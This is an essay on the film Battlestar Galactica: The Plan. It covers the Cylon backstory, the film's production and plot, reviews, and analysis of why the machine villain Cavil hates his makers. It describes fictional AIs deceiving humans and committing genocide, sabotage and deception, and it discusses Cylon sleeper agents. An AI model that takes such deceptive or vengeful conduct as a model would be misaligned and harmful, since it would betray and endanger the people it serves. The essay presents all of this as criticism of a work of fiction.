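# Battlestar Galactica: The Plan, and why its machine villain hates his makers

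## What is The Plan, and what does a viewer need to know first?

*Battlestar Galactica: The Plan* is a 112-minute science-fiction film that Universal released straight to DVD in October 2009. Edward James Olmos directed it and Jane Espenson wrote it. It is part of the American television series *Battlestar Galactica*, which remade a 1970s show, began with a miniseries in 2003 and ended in March 2009. In the series, a machine race called the Cylons destroys the human worlds, the Twelve Colonies, with nuclear weapons and then hunts the survivors through space. The film retells the attack and the first two seasons from the point of view of Cavil, the Cylon who leads the extermination. Cavil, played by Dean Stockwell, has a flesh body and passes for an elderly man. He exists in many copies, and the film follows two of them. Galactica-Cavil hides in the human fleet as a priest and directs the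 sabotage there. Caprica-Cavil lives among resistance fighters on the planet Caprica and changes his mind about the extermination.

The film assumes its audience has seen the series. Axmaker (2010), in *Battlestar Galactica*, a review for Video Librarian, recommended it to fans but warned that it "won't make sense to those unfamiliar with the series". Most of the background a newcomer lacks comes from one late episode, "No Exit", which Battlestar Wiki's *No Exit* summarizes scene by scene. Ronald D. Moore, who developed and ran the series, recorded a commentary on that episode, which fans transcribed as Battlestar Wiki's *Podcast:No Exit*. Moore admits there that the episode probably gives the audience more backstory than any other.

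### The history behind the film

The people of the Twelve Colonies built the first Centurions, metal Cylons, as servants and soldiers. The Centurions rebelled, and the war was still going on when five strangers arrived.

These were the Final Five: Ellen Tigh, her husband Saul, Samuel Anders, Galen Tyrol and Tory Foster. They were also Cylons, but from a much older line than the Centurions. Humans on the planet Kobol had made their ancestors thousands of years earlier. Their people had moved to a planet called Earth, where they lived much as humans do and had children in the ordinary way, until nuclear weapons wiped them out.

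The Five escaped because they had rebuilt resurrection, a lost technology of their ancestors. When a Cylon dies within range of the right equipment, the equipment receives its memories and puts them into a new body, which wakes up as the same person. If a Cylon dies out of range, the death is final. Tricia Helfer, who plays the Number Six model, says in *Reaching Daybreak* (2024), /Film's oral history of the last season, that the death of one of her characters hurt because it was permanent.

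The Five woke up on a ship above their dead planet and set out to warn the other tribes to treat their machines well. They had no faster-than-light drive, so they travelled at close to the speed of light. Time slowed for them while about two thousand years passed outside the ship, and they arrived too late to prevent the war.

The Centurions had been trying to make Cylons of flesh, but had got no further than the Hybrids, which could not live on their own. The Five offered to help if the Centurions would stop fighting, and the Centurions agreed. The result was eight models of humanoid Cylon, all with resurrection. Each model is a numbered design whose copies share a face and many traits, but they live separate lives and can come to want different things. Helfer played the Sixes as identical twins who had grown up apart.

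Cavil was the first model, Number One, and helped to build the rest. Ellen named him John after her own father and gave him her father's looks. (Moore, in the commentary, thinks the line about the father probably went in the edit. It is in the episode, and Cavil delivers part of it himself, sarcastically.)

One of the eight models no longer exists. Cavil thought Ellen preferred Number Seven, Daniel, and out of jealousy he destroyed the whole line by tampering with the fluid in which the copies were growing. The writers had said that there were twelve Cylon models and had made the pilot Sharon Valerii a Number Eight before they thought of the Final Five. Eight and five make thirteen, so killing off one model brought the total back to twelve. Fans then decided that Daniel must be the key to a larger mystery, and Moore had to talk them out of it. In Gizmodo's *Daniel Was Battlestar's Biggest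 Fiasco, Says Ron Moore*, he explains that Daniel was only a Cain and Abel allegory to show the depth of Cavil's resentment.

After Daniel, Cavil turned on his makers. He trapped the Five in a compartment and let the oxygen out. Their memories downloaded as usual, but he put them into storage instead of giving them new bodies. The Cylons call this boxing, and Cavil later does it to the entire Number Three line after one of them finds out who the Five are. He eventually released the Five into new bodies, starting with Saul, replaced their memories with invented human pasts, and left them to live in the Colonies as ordinary people. He also blocked the other surviving models from thinking about the Five, so only the Cavils know the whole story.

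The false memories seem to last only as long as the body does. When Ellen dies during the third season and resurrects, she wakes up screaming and remembers who she is within moments. Cavil appears to have counted on this. As Ellen works it out in "No Exit", he wanted the Five to live among humans, see the worst of them, die, and wake up ready to admit that they had been wrong to make him so human. At the start of The Plan, the Cavils have a new body waiting for each of the Five. The attack on the Colonies is supposed to kill the Five so that they resurrect in these bodies, but all five survive.

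The attack comes forty years after the first war. The 50,298 survivors are in a fleet that gathers around the Galactica, an old warship about to be retired. Its commander is William Adama, played by Olmos. Saul Tigh is Adama's second in command, and Tyrol is the chief of the hangar deck. Anders, a professional athlete, is stranded on Caprica with his team. Tigh, Tyrol and Anders don't know that they are Cylons.

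Sharon Valerii, whose fellow pilots call her Boomer, also doesn't know she is a Cylon. She is a sleeper agent who believes she is human until somebody triggers her hidden identity, and then she has orders to carry out. The Five have no orders, and Cavil put them among the humans to suffer and to learn.

### Two sets of makers

Cavil therefore has two sets of makers. Humans built the Centurions, who are in a sense his ancestors, and the Final Five built Cavil himself. In "No Exit" he resents both. He wants justice for the Centurions, whom humans kept as slaves, and he blames Ellen for giving him a human body and human limits.

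People writing about the film have confused the two. The reviewer for DVD Talk wondered whether the Cylons had simply underestimated "their architects", meaning the humans. The sales blurb on Microsoft's *Battlestar Galactica* page goes straight from robot servants who rebelled to Cylons who "evolved and now they look like us", and leaves out the Five. The mistake is forgivable because the series' own opening text gave the same shortened account (man created the Cylons, they rebelled, they evolved), and for most of the show's run the audience had no reason to doubt it.

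But the difference matters a great deal for judging Cavil, because the billions of people he kills neither made nor enslaved him, and he takes care to keep the five who did make him available. Responsibility could be traced further back, since humans on Kobol made the ancestors of the Five, as Tory Foster points out in "No Exit". Saul Tigh answers that everyone has to own a share of it: the humans for what they did, the Five for making the humanoid models, and those models for the killing.

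David Eick, who created the new series with Moore, told /Film that the show made its Cylons look human to stay within a basic-cable budget. Men in robot suits were out of the question, and computer-generated robots were expensive and not yet reliable. This production choice gave Cavil the flesh body he complains about in a speech that the film reuses at its close.

### How the film came about

The financing for *The Plan* was in place before the story. An earlier television film, *Razor* (2007), had sold very well abroad and on DVD, and the Sci Fi Channel, which renamed itself Syfy in 2009, saw a way to get expensive programmes for a lower licence fee. Mark Stern, its head of original programming, said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battlestar Galactica’: Edward James Olmos will direct Cylon-centric special feature* (2008) that the channel went to Moore once the finances were in place, and Moore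 came back with an idea from the writers. Espenson gave a broadly consistent account in a July 2009 interview with Chris Ullrich of the Flickcast, saying she believed the network had started the project by asking whether the series had another film in it.

The film website CHUD reported that, according to Espenson's commentary on the disc, the writers had pitched three films, but only one was possible because most of them had moved on to other jobs. Espenson had joined the series late and was the only writer still under contract, so she wrote the script instead of David Weddle and Bradley Thompson. Its basic structure already existed.

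The channel announced the film on 7 August 2008, and shooting began on 8 September. ComicMix's *Battlestar Galactica’ Telefilm Begins Shooting Monday* (2008) listed most of the Cylon actors and an expected broadcast in 2009, soon after the last episodes of the series. Espenson remembers the work as a "logistical nightmare". Every new scene had to fit between scenes that other people had written and shot years before, and people kept calling to say that a character could not yet have known something. Workers were also demolishing the sets during the shoot, which dictated the order of filming.

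In 2008, Stern was concerned that new viewers should be able to jump right in. But by the time the series ended in March 2009, Moore was telling the Los Angeles Times in *‘Battlestar Galactica’ finale* that the film was a companion piece for people who already loved the show.

When Ullrich described the film as the story from the Cylon perspective, Espenson replied that this was technically correct but perhaps misleading, because it shows events through two particular Cylons rather than the Cylons as a group. The film reveals little about what the Cylons in general wanted or how Cavil talked them into genocide.

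The title refers to the opening of the series, which had long promised that the Cylons had a plan. Some viewers felt that they never found out what it was. In April 2009 Espenson told Clayton Neuman of AMC that answering this was "very much at the center of the movie", and that she wanted the film to feel like a gift to observant fans. Fifteen years later, in the /Film history, she said that there was no plan, and that the unstoppable enemy turned out to be "just people with parental issues". A podcast page, Syfy's *Battlestar Galacticast bonus*, advertises her appearance with the line "There was never a plan!" These statements can be partly reconciled, because a film can answer the question of what the plan was by showing how little of one there was. A fan who bought the disc because of the April interview might still have felt a bit cheated.

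Olmos told Collider that the film had started out "almost like a clip show", a string of unconnected incidents, and that he had turned it into a story. In his account, love connects the incidents. In io9's *Olmos Talks BSG's Unanswered Questions*, he says the Cylons fail because they run into this human emotion unprepared. Olmos loved *The Boy with Green Hair* (1948), an anti-war film in which Stockwell had starred as a child, and he dressed a boy whom Cavil befriends in a hand-stitched copy of Stockwell's costume. He wanted the boy's hair to be green too, but Espenson and the studio refused.

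The "clip show" worry came from the film's format, which combines footage from the miniseries and the series with new scenes. A viewer sees a familiar event and then what the Cylons were doing behind the scenes. In *The Cylons did not have "The Plan"*, a 2009 post on the blog Brad Ideas, Brad Templeton estimated that about 20 per cent of the film was reused footage. He thought "clip show" was the wrong criticism and that the new material felt more like deleted scenes.

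Templeton also points out that Cavil first appears at the very end of the second season and became the mastermind of the attack only in the fourth. Moore says in his commentary that the role grew "organically" because Stockwell was so strong in the part and Cavil was already leading the villains. According to io9's *Olmos*, a report from the 2009 Comic-Con, Moore told reporters that choosing Cavil's viewpoint for the film helped to solidify the character's place in the mythology. Fans call this retroactive continuity, or a retcon, meaning a later story that changes what an earlier one meant.

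In Cavil's first episode, Tyrol is afraid that he may be a Cylon. Cavil, posing as a priest, jokes that he can't be, because Cavil has never seen him at the meetings. The writers had not yet decided that Tyrol was a Cylon when they came up with that line. The later backstory makes the joke much nastier, since Cavil does go to the meetings and knows precisely why Tyrol doesn't. Oddly, the film leaves the line out. Nearly everything Cavil does in The Plan is good evidence of how Moore and Espenson understood him in 2008, but no evidence of what the writers of the first season had in mind.

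The film came out on DVD, Blu-ray and download on 27 October 2009. Syfy broadcast it on 10 January 2010, though Boucher (2009), in *New trailer for ‘Battlestar Galactica’*, had expected it on television in November 2009.

Olmos had high hopes for the disc. "They'll have to do another," he told the Comic-Con crowd in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edward James Olmos* (2009), though he didn't say how many sales that would take. By October he was annoyed with people who had downloaded a leaked copy. The Numbers, an industry tracker, estimated first-week American sales at 223,144 copies, which put the disc sixth in its *United States Combined DVD and Blu-ray Sales Chart* (2009). After three weeks the DVD alone had sold about 298,000 copies for some $5.6 million and had dropped to 27th, according to The Numbers' *United States DVD Sales Chart for Week Ending November 15, 2009* (2009).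 Both sales figures are extrapolated from surveys of shops. No further film about the Galactica's crew followed. The franchise turned to prequels instead, with *Caprica*, which lasted one season, and *Blood and Chrome*, which never got beyond its pilot.

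## What happens in the film, and why does the extermination fail?

The film opens near its end, with guards walking two Cavils to an airlock on the Galactica while the two argue about whether the extermination was a mistake. The story then jumps back about ten months, to a ship where two Cavils stand over the bodies they have waiting for the Final Five. According to Battlestar Wiki's *The Plan*, they expect the Five to wake up there after the attack and apologise for thinking well of humanity. One Cavil will sit with Ellen Tigh on the planet Picon when the bombs fall, because he wants to experience the holocaust in person. The other is going to Caprica.

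The prediction will come true only if the Five die and then change their minds. Cavil gets an early hint about the second part in a topless bar on Picon, where he tells Ellen that some people need correcting. Ellen, who doesn't know that they are both Cylons, replies that people who let others make them change or apologise are selling themselves out. He is visibly annoyed, and the bombs hit shortly afterwards.

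### The attack

A Number Six who has seduced the scientist Gaius Baltar gives Cavil the access codes to the Colonies' defence computers. Cavil advises her to poison herself before the bombs arrive. Dozens of basestars, the large Cylon warships, jump to the Colonies. A Hybrid, the living control system of a Cylon ship, breaks into the defence network, and the human warships lose power and drift. Each Cylon missile splits into more than a dozen nuclear warheads. The Hybrid recites what is burning on one world after another, and Cylons hidden among the humans smile. Epsicokhan (2010), in *Jammer's Review*, found the attack the most visceral part of the film, but CHUD called the computer graphics atrocious.

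All of the Five survive. Cavil shields Ellen from the shock wave, and when she is lying badly hurt in the ruins, he tells her that she isn't going to die yet because she has more to learn. Anders also has a Cylon nearby, as his team's doctor is a Number Four called Simon. The other three are just lucky. Templeton, on Brad Ideas, put the odds against all three surviving at about 15 thousand trillion to one. That is too high because he counted one piece of luck twice, as Saul Tigh and Tyrol serve on the same ship, but on his own figures the corrected odds are still around 60 billion to one. He would have found it simpler if Cavil had meant the Five to live all along, but the opening scene rules that out. CHUD's reviewer had the same complaint at first, then decided that the coincidence suited the last seasons of the series, in which God is quietly steering events.

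### The sabotage in the fleet

Cavil reaches the Galactica with the refugees and puts up flyers asking whether people have heard of the plan. The flyers look like religious leaflets to humans, but they invite the Cylons hidden in the fleet to a meeting in his chapel. There he reminds the Cylons that the original plan was to kill all the humans, download into new bodies and bring justice to the universe. That plan has failed, so he gives each of them a job.

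Boomer is Cavil's best-placed agent. She has access to explosives, and he can switch her Cylon self on and off with a small elephant statue. As a Cylon, she suggests blowing up the ship's water tanks. Cavil agrees but wants her to kill herself in the explosion. She argues that her relationship with Tyrol makes her cover too good to waste. Cavil laughs because she has picked one of the Five, and tells her to kill herself anyway. She plants the charges and then has doubts, so he switches her back to her human self, who panics over the missing detonators. The explosion throws 60 per cent of the Galactica's water into space, and Boomer later finds a new supply.

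She attempts suicide but survives, then destroys a Cylon basestar on Adama's orders. As Adama congratulates her, she shoots him twice in the chest, but he lives. Cavil visits her cell to complain, and she admits that she is reluctant to continue the genocide and drawn to her human life. He switches her back and leaves. Soon afterwards, Cally Henderson, a member of the deck crew, shoots her dead.

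In the film, Boomer's Cylon side hesitates too, whereas viewers of the series could assume that her sabotage was pure programming. Mark Oshiro, in *Mark Watches ‘Battlestar Galactica’: The Plan*, loved this discovery, but Epsicokhan found her more interesting when her actions were as much a mystery to her as to the audience. Espenson needed the change because the film is about Cylons who lose the will to kill, and a malfunction would have made Boomer's failure a technical fault.

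The humans can recognise Doral, a Number Five, because they have already exposed another copy. Cavil complains that Doral is even wearing the same jacket as the other copy. Doral objects that the other jacket was burgundy and his is teal, a line that Epsicokhan and some other reviewers quote with pleasure. Cavil gives him a suicide vest, and seventeen days after the attack Doral tries to kill Adama with it. Saul Tigh steps in, Adama survives, and the bomb damages a corridor. President Laura Roslin then announces that Cylons can look human and circulates pictures of Doral and Leoben, a Number Two.

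Shelly Godfrey, a Number Six, has to discredit Baltar, who is building a device to detect Cylons. Cavil reasons that if they smash the device, Baltar will build another. Godfrey accuses Baltar of helping with the attack and produces a photograph of him planting a bomb at the defence mainframe, but Felix Gaeta, an officer on the Galactica, shows that the photograph is fake. Cavil accuses Godfrey of failing because she loves Baltar, which she denies. He makes her go out of an airlock, with orders to report the fleet's position once she resurrects.

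Leoben's job is to crack the military's communications so that the Cylons can listen in and contact their own ships. He manages to listen in, then becomes fascinated by a pilot he hears on the radio, Kara Thrace, known as Starbuck. She taught herself to fly a captured Cylon fighter, which he takes as proof that she has a special destiny. Cavil dismisses the idea. Marines catch Leoben, Starbuck interrogates him, and Roslin has him thrown out of an airlock.

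A Simon also lives in the fleet, on a ship called the Cybele, with his human wife, Giana, and her daughter, neither of whom knows what he is. Cavil turns up at their dinner table and introduces himself as Simon's childhood priest. Simon offers to use his work as a medic to kill people one at a time. Cavil wants him to blow up the Cybele, and Simon eventually agrees on condition that his family is safe. Cavil replies that Simon shouldn't want them safe, because if they die now they will never find out what he is. Instead, Simon leaves a note that reads "Love outlasts death," rigs an airlock and goes out of it alone. He is beyond the range of any resurrection ship, so he dies for good.

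That leaves one agent, another Six, who works as a prostitute. While drinking with Cavil, she lists all the failures and tells him what went wrong: "You can't declare war on love." He says he thinks he already has. Epsicokhan found the speech too obviously meant for the audience, since the film had already shown everything in it.

Her verdict is also too neat. It fits Simon exactly, Boomer fairly well, and Leoben if obsession counts as love. It doesn't fit Doral, who did as he was told and failed because Tigh got in the way. It may fit Godfrey. Gaeta remarks that the photograph is such a poor fake that somebody might have wanted to be found out, and if Cavil is right about her feelings, perhaps she did. Templeton thinks instead that the Cylons really meant to ruin Baltar, and he finds it absurd that the model that got into a planetary defence system can't fake a photograph convincingly.

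Templeton's larger complaint is that Cavil's methods are hopeless. The Cylons have a senior pilot on board with access to bombs, and they could have jumped a fighter carrying a nuclear weapon right next to the Galactica. One possible excuse is that no resurrection ship is in range when Simon dies, so a nuclear explosion on the Galactica that day would have killed Tigh and Tyrol permanently and left nobody to apologise to Cavil. But he gives Boomer and Doral no such reason for restraint, and he is furious when Adama lives, so it seems more likely that he hasn't thought about it.

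### Caprica, the rifle and the boy

On Caprica, Anders and his team have formed a resistance group based in a high school. Their first raid uses a bomb hidden in a severed Centurion leg. It goes badly, several of them die, and Anders wants to give up the leadership. Later they ambush a group of Dorals who are burning human corpses. A Cavil who was inspecting the grave lies down among the bodies and calls for help, and the fighters take him home as a rescued priest. He is stunned to find that Anders is their leader.

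Caprica-Cavil is supposed to betray the camp but keeps putting it off. The team's doctor, a Simon who has been with them since before the attack, asks why, and Cavil says he has promised to hear Anders's confession. In io9's review, *Battlestar Galactica Movie Reveals The Cylons Never Actually Had A Plan*, Newitz objects that this Simon seems to know who Anders really is, when only the Cavils should. Cavil has hardly softened yet. When Starbuck arrives on a mission and falls for Anders, Cavil decides she is beneath Anders and arranges with Simon to send her to the Farm, where other Simons experiment on human women. She stabs one of them and escapes.

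After the failed raid, Anders eventually confesses to cowardice and vanity. Cavil absolves him and asks whether he could forgive the Cylons, considering how much stronger the attack has made him. Anders walks off angry. Months later, when most of his people are dead, he tells Cavil how much he loves them. Cavil demands to know why he still loves the dead, and Anders answers that death doesn't change love.

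When Starbuck comes back with a rescue party, Cavil aims a rifle at the embracing couple, remembers this and lowers it. A shot would have killed Starbuck, but Anders would have woken up in a new body with his memories back, as the original plan required. By sparing them, Cavil gives up both the killing and the lesson he had planned for his makers.

Olmos cuts between this scene and one on the Galactica, where a neglected boy of about nine has been hanging around the chapel. Galactica-Cavil has thrown him out more than once. After the Six's speech, he lets the boy in, feeds him and slices an apple for him. The boy says that his name is John, which is also Cavil's name, and that they have become friends. Cavil tells him that friends are dangerous and stabs him to death.

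Templeton thought the boy was in this scene only to remind viewers that Cavil is cold, and Oshiro couldn't see what motivated the murder. David Churchill, in Critics at Large's *Better SF* (2010), thought the murder made complete sense for the character and that one murder horrifies an audience more than billions of deaths. The timing supports Churchill, because the boy offers Cavil affection just after Cavil has heard that it ruined every one of his agents. Cavil has fully understood the Six, and he kills the boy as a precaution.

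### The truce and the airlock

That night on Caprica, Cavil slips into the woods and meets a Six, who tells him the Cylons have voted for a ceasefire. He offers to take the message to the humans. On the Galactica, Tyrol recognises his face. Guards bring Galactica-Cavil to the brig, where he insists he is human until he sees his double in the cell. Adama and Tigh hear the offer and decide to put both Cavils out of an airlock.

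All of the Five watch the two Cavils go past, which isn't the reunion either Cavil had imagined. In the airlock, Caprica-Cavil says that the attack was a mistake. The Cavils wanted the Five to love them more than the humans, and killing the humans could only make the Five love the humans more. Galactica-Cavil is unmoved. A resurrection ship is in range, and once they have both downloaded, he plans to have his brother boxed and go back to destroying the fleet. Caprica-Cavil holds out his hand, and Galactica-Cavil takes it. They drift into space while Cavil's speech from "No Exit" plays.

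These scenes rework the end of "Lay Down Your Burdens", the two-part story that closed the second season in 2006. In the original, Galactica-Cavil appears to know about the truce already and speaks in favor of it. Espenson and Olmos cut most of those lines, presumably because a Cavil who supports peace in the brig and promises more killing in the airlock would be confusing, though the lines could easily have been explained as a prisoner's lies. Roslin suggests the airlock in the original, but Mary McDonnell, who played her, doesn't appear in the film, so redubbed dialogue gives the idea to Tigh. The original broadcast never showed the execution, which many viewers took to be permanent.

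The film's biggest omission is the reason for the truce. Templeton complains that the film never shows how the Cylons came to reverse their decision. The original episode at least partly explained this. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Lay Down Your Burdens, Part II*, Caprica-Cavil reports that two "war heroes" persuaded the others that the attack and the pursuit were errors. They were the Six who had been Baltar's lover and the resurrected Boomer, who had both lived among humans and loved one. Showing them persuade the others would have been the best evidence for Espenson's theme.

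### Does living among humans make the difference?

Many of the favourable reviews take up this theme. Axmaker saw a monolithic enemy turning into individuals whose ties to humans had changed them. Flick Filosopher, a film review site, said that if you spend long enough with your enemies, you stop seeing them as enemies. Oshiro thought the extermination was doomed from the start because the Cylons had spent so little real time with the people they meant to kill.

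Galactica-Cavil is the obvious counterexample. He lives among humans for most of a year, listens to their troubles as a priest, and eventually stabs a child. The doctor on Caprica is a better counterexample, though critics tend to overlook him. He works with Anders's team before the attack, smiles when he sees the mushroom clouds, and lives with the survivors for weeks while pressing Cavil to hand them over. He is the same model as the Simon on the Cybele and has the same sort of job. Templeton adds the Simons of the Farm, who cheerfully experiment on prisoners, though they never lived with their victims as neighbours.

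Battlestar Wiki notes that the three models most interested in humans later argue for peace, while the three least interested do not. This could just as well be because Cylons who already like humans seek them out.

The two Simons differ because one of them has a wife and a daughter. Attachment to a particular person seems to make the difference, and living nearby only provides the opportunity. This doesn't quite explain Caprica-Cavil, because Anders, who changes Cavil's mind, is himself a Cylon and one of the five people whose good opinion Cavil has wanted from the beginning. Galactica-Cavil had Ellen, Saul Tigh and Tyrol close at hand and even counselled Tyrol, but none of them told him anything like what Anders told his brother. That may be the whole difference between the two Cavils. Epsicokhan noticed that the film doesn't explain why two identical people end up so far apart, and was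 happy to leave the question open.

### The critics, and the plan that wasn't there

Epsicokhan gave the film two and a half stars out of four, finding it fragmentary and probably unnecessary but good on how the two Cavils grow apart. CHUD's reviewer, who gave it five out of ten, also liked that idea but thought it came too late. He grew tired of being shown that Cavil was behind incidents from the first season, which takes up more than half of the running time. He also asked why the Cylons harvest ovaries at the Farm if they aim to kill every human, which nobody in the film explains. The blog Cultural Learnings called the film "a qualified failure" whose interesting story gets lost in the gap-filling. Newitz was unimpressed that Cavil's scheme amounted to nuking humanity so that his parents would apologize and hug him. Nearly everyone who disliked the film still liked Simon and Giana.

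At the positive end, Hickerson (2009), in *DVD Review*, gave the film five out of five and thought it added weight to Cavil's death in the last episode of the series. Al (2009), in *Oh, look–an airlock. How handy*, enjoyed it but compared it to caulk because it fills cracks. Most of these reviewers agree about what is in the film but differ over whether a few good scenes about Simon and the Cavils make up for the filler.

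While the series was still running, a reviewer for Strange Horizons complained that no one knew what the plan was, and the people making the programme didn't know either. At a reunion panel in Austin in June 2017, after fourteen years of being asked about it, Moore said that David Eick had wanted a punchy last line for the opening titles and proposed "and they have a plan". CinemaBlend's *Why Battlestar Galactica Never Revealed The Cylons' Plan* quotes Moore as saying he objected that they didn't have one. Eick told Moore to trust him, saying it was marketing and they would figure it out later.

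The A.V. Club's *Battlestar writers finally admit that the Cylons never had “a plan”* argued that the film had more or less made this clear already by showing that the Cylons were as muddled as the humans who built them. Al had interpreted the title similarly in 2009, saying that the plan was only to kill everyone and that the film was really about what happens when it fails and you are stuck with the people you demonised.

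This works for about half of the film. Simon asks Cavil whether he actually has a plan, and Cavil gets upset about how badly everything is going. Espenson almost certainly wrote that exchange with the title sequence in mind. But the same script also puts Cavil in charge of nearly all the sabotage in the first season, which had looked like the work of separate agents, so the Cylons seem to have more of a plan than they did before the film.

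## Why does Cavil hate his makers?

The speech that plays over the two drifting bodies comes from "No Exit", where Cavil delivers it to Ellen Tigh, his prisoner on a Cylon ship since her resurrection. He has recently watched a star explode and is furious about how little of it he could perceive.

"I want to see gamma rays, I want to hear X-rays," Cavil tells her, and he would like to smell dark matter as well. Gamma rays and X-rays are light with wavelengths too short for human eyes, and dark matter is invisible material that astronomers infer from its gravity. Cavil knows he is putting this badly, and he complains that he has to squeeze complex ideas into "this stupid limiting spoken language". He wants to reach out with something other than "prehensile paws" and feel the wind of a supernova flowing over him. He says that as a machine he could know and experience far more, but he is stuck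 in an absurd body because his five makers thought God wanted it that way.

Ryan Mottesheard, the show's script coordinator, wrote "No Exit" as his first script. Some of the speech may be Moore's, though, because he had drafted the earlier scenes between Ellen and Cavil for his own episode and handed them over when it got too crowded. In the commentary that Battlestar Wiki transcribes, Moore calls the speech "the heart of the matter" for Cavil and for the Cylons generally. He also finds it ironic that Cavil loathes his human limits when his frustration and anger come from the human part of him.

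Ellen replies that the Five deliberately made the humanoid models as human as they could. The human form gave them free will, creativity, compassion and love. After Cavil leaves, Boomer, who has sided with him, asks Ellen whether she regrets it. When Ellen says she doesn't, Boomer asks whom she is supposed to love.

Ellen explains well why she gave Cavil feelings, but not why she left him unable to see X-rays. He could presumably have had both compassion and the ability to see them. Ben Scarlato (2009) took roughly this view in *No Exit*, a column for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought people should try to overcome their human imperfections and gain new abilities, and that with prudence they could keep their compassion and creativity. He admitted that enhancement might have drawbacks. Critics of the cognitive enhancement drugs of the time worried that the drugs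 sharpened focus but reduced creativity, and Scarlato advised caution while looking forward to better ones.

Cavil's charge about God is only partly fair. The Centurions had come to believe in one loving God, and Ellen hoped this belief would end the violence between humans and machines. But if anybody asked for bodies of flesh, it was the Centurions, whom Cavil claims to be avenging.

### Would a better body have stopped him?

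Templeton, in *Cavil's Evil Plan rewrites the whole show*, a post from the week after the episode, said he couldn't identify with a villain who destroys humanity because he dislikes being in a human body. It is hard to disagree, since killing billions of people doesn't give Cavil any extra senses. If he doesn't want to be human, he could become something else, far from any humans. In the original truce scene, from 2006, one of the Cavils recommends more or less that, saying the Cylons should "be the best machines the universe has ever seen" instead of hijacking humanity's path.

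He doesn't seem to put much effort into getting a new body either. About twenty years before "No Exit", the Cavils deleted the part of their programming that made them sleep, so that they would stop dreaming. They can alter themselves when they want to. But when the humans destroy the Resurrection Hub, the installation on which all resurrection depends, Cavil begs Ellen to help him rebuild the system, and then threatens to open her skull and take the knowledge out. Success would have put him into another copy of the same old man. (In his defence, he may not know how to build anything better. He helped with the later models, but evidently never mastered the hardest part.)

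Caprica-Cavil is a cleaner test of whether Cavil's body explains his violence. He gives up the killing even though he has the same eyes and hands at the end of the film as at the beginning.

### Justice for the Centurions

Ellen asks Cavil why he has spent so much time on vengeance and murder if he finds human traits so poisonous. He answers that his Centurion forebears were slaves and that he wants justice for them. He also uses the word "justice" in the film, when speaking to the agents in his chapel.

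Robert Sharp takes this grievance seriously in "When Machines Get Souls", his chapter of Eberl's *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008). He draws on the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that the powerful had invented the earliest moralities by calling their own strength, beauty and fame good. Slaves couldn't compete on those terms, so they developed a rival morality that praised humility and patience, held that every soul counts equally before God, and made the strong feel guilty about being strong. Nietzsche's main example was the rise of Christianity under the Romans. Sharp compares the humans, who worship Greek gods, to the Romans, and the Cylons, who have one God and believe they have souls, to the early Christians. The Cylons gained their freedom after the first war but still resented the humans. They want their former masters to respect them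 as equals, and the quickest way to become their equals is to bring them down.

Sharp wrote before "No Exit", when viewers had no reason to think anyone but humans had made the Cylons. His reading suits Leoben and the Sixes much better than it suits Cavil, who believes in neither God nor the soul. Cavil wants greater powers, which is closer to what Nietzsche's masters admired. He was also never a slave, at least on the simplest reading of the backstory, because the Five made him after the war and Ellen raised him as a boy. In *No Exit Notes*, Templeton was puzzled that Cavil still talks about the humans who "enslaved us", and wondered whether the Centurions had moved their own memories into the new bodies. A reader replied that Cavil also calls the Centurions his cousins, and that by "us" he probably means machines.

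Cavil's treatment of the Centurions undermines his claim to want justice for his relatives. The Centurions who fought the first war could think for themselves. Sharp quotes Adama's explanation, in the third season, that the humanoid Cylons deliberately programmed later Centurions so that they wouldn't become self-aware and resist orders. Sharp calls this a major hypocrisy in Cylon society. According to Battlestar Wiki, Cavil is the only real candidate for having done it, since the Five had travelled to the humans to tell them to treat their machines well.

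They describe the new Centurions as drones without sentience. In *Surviving a robot uprising*, Templeton interpreted them as aware but inhibited, which would make their slavery perhaps more extreme than any the humans had imposed. So Cavil has either replaced his ancestors with machines that lack sentience or become a slave owner himself.

In the fourth season Cavil also has the Raiders, which are living fighter craft, lobotomised after they break off an attack on the human fleet. Natalie, a Six who leads the Cylons opposed to him, demands that he stop and reveals that she has given the Centurions back their free will. The Centurions then shoot Cavil and the others in the room. Cavil is appalled at what she has done and warns more than once that the rebels have no idea what they have unleashed. His reaction is odd, because he went to war over the enslavement of Centurions.

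By the last episode he is willing to trade the cause away. He has taken a child hostage on the Galactica, and Saul Tigh offers him resurrection if he releases her and leaves humanity alone. Cavil agrees and calls off his troops. The bargain lets the humans off and gives the Centurions nothing. (It collapses a few minutes later because of a quarrel among the Five, and Cavil shoots himself.)

### The favourite children

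Jealousy explains more of what Cavil does. It had already made him wipe out the Daniel line, and humans had nothing to do with that. His makers, the Final Five, also loved humanity.

In the airlock, Caprica-Cavil, a Cavil himself, says that the Cavils wanted the Five to love them best. That would explain why Cavil spends so much of his time on five people while he is in charge of a genocide. In Battlestar Wiki's account of the film, he sits over the injured Ellen on a refugee ship and talks himself into keeping her alive, because she has yet to understand her mistake in loving something as immoral and imperfect as humanity. Jevon Phillips, who reviewed "No Exit" for the Los Angeles Times, thought that Cavil despised the humans but might hate the Five even more. "Hate" may not be quite the right word, since Cavil keeps a new body ready for each of them.

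In "No Exit", Ellen apologises to Cavil, forgives him and reaches out to touch him. Moore says in his commentary that you really want Cavil to let her, but Cavil rejects her and walks out. This seems hard to explain if all he wanted was his mother's love. Perhaps it is the wrong apology, because he wants Ellen to admit that she was wrong to make him so human, and she has already told Boomer that she has no regrets. Accepting her forgiveness would also mean accepting that he was the one at fault.

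Templeton saw a different problem eight months before the film came out. Once Cavil has killed all the humans, he can no longer show the Five how bad humans are. Templeton concluded that Cavil didn't want to destroy the fleet and that the long chase was a sham. The Plan rules this out, because Galactica-Cavil spends months trying to destroy the fleet and is miserable when he fails. But Templeton was right that the killing defeats its own purpose, and Caprica-Cavil comes to a similar conclusion. Jealousy justifies genocide no better than a grievance about eyes and hands does, but it explains it better, because jealous people do attack their rivals, even though this rarely wins them love.

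Jealousy may account for some of the anger in the speech. The Five made Cavil in the likeness of people they loved, so he takes the body he complains about as evidence that they would have liked him better as a human. Moore might instead treat the body as the main grievance and the rest as a result of it, but that reading makes it harder to explain why Caprica-Cavil stops.

### Cain, Oedipus and Pinocchio

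Several critics focused on Cavil's family relationships. Alan Sepinwall of The Star-Ledger called him a cruel hybrid of Cain, Oedipus and "a kind of Pinocchio in reverse", since Cavil is more or less a real boy who wants to be a machine. Moore also compared Cavil to Cain, referring to Daniel.

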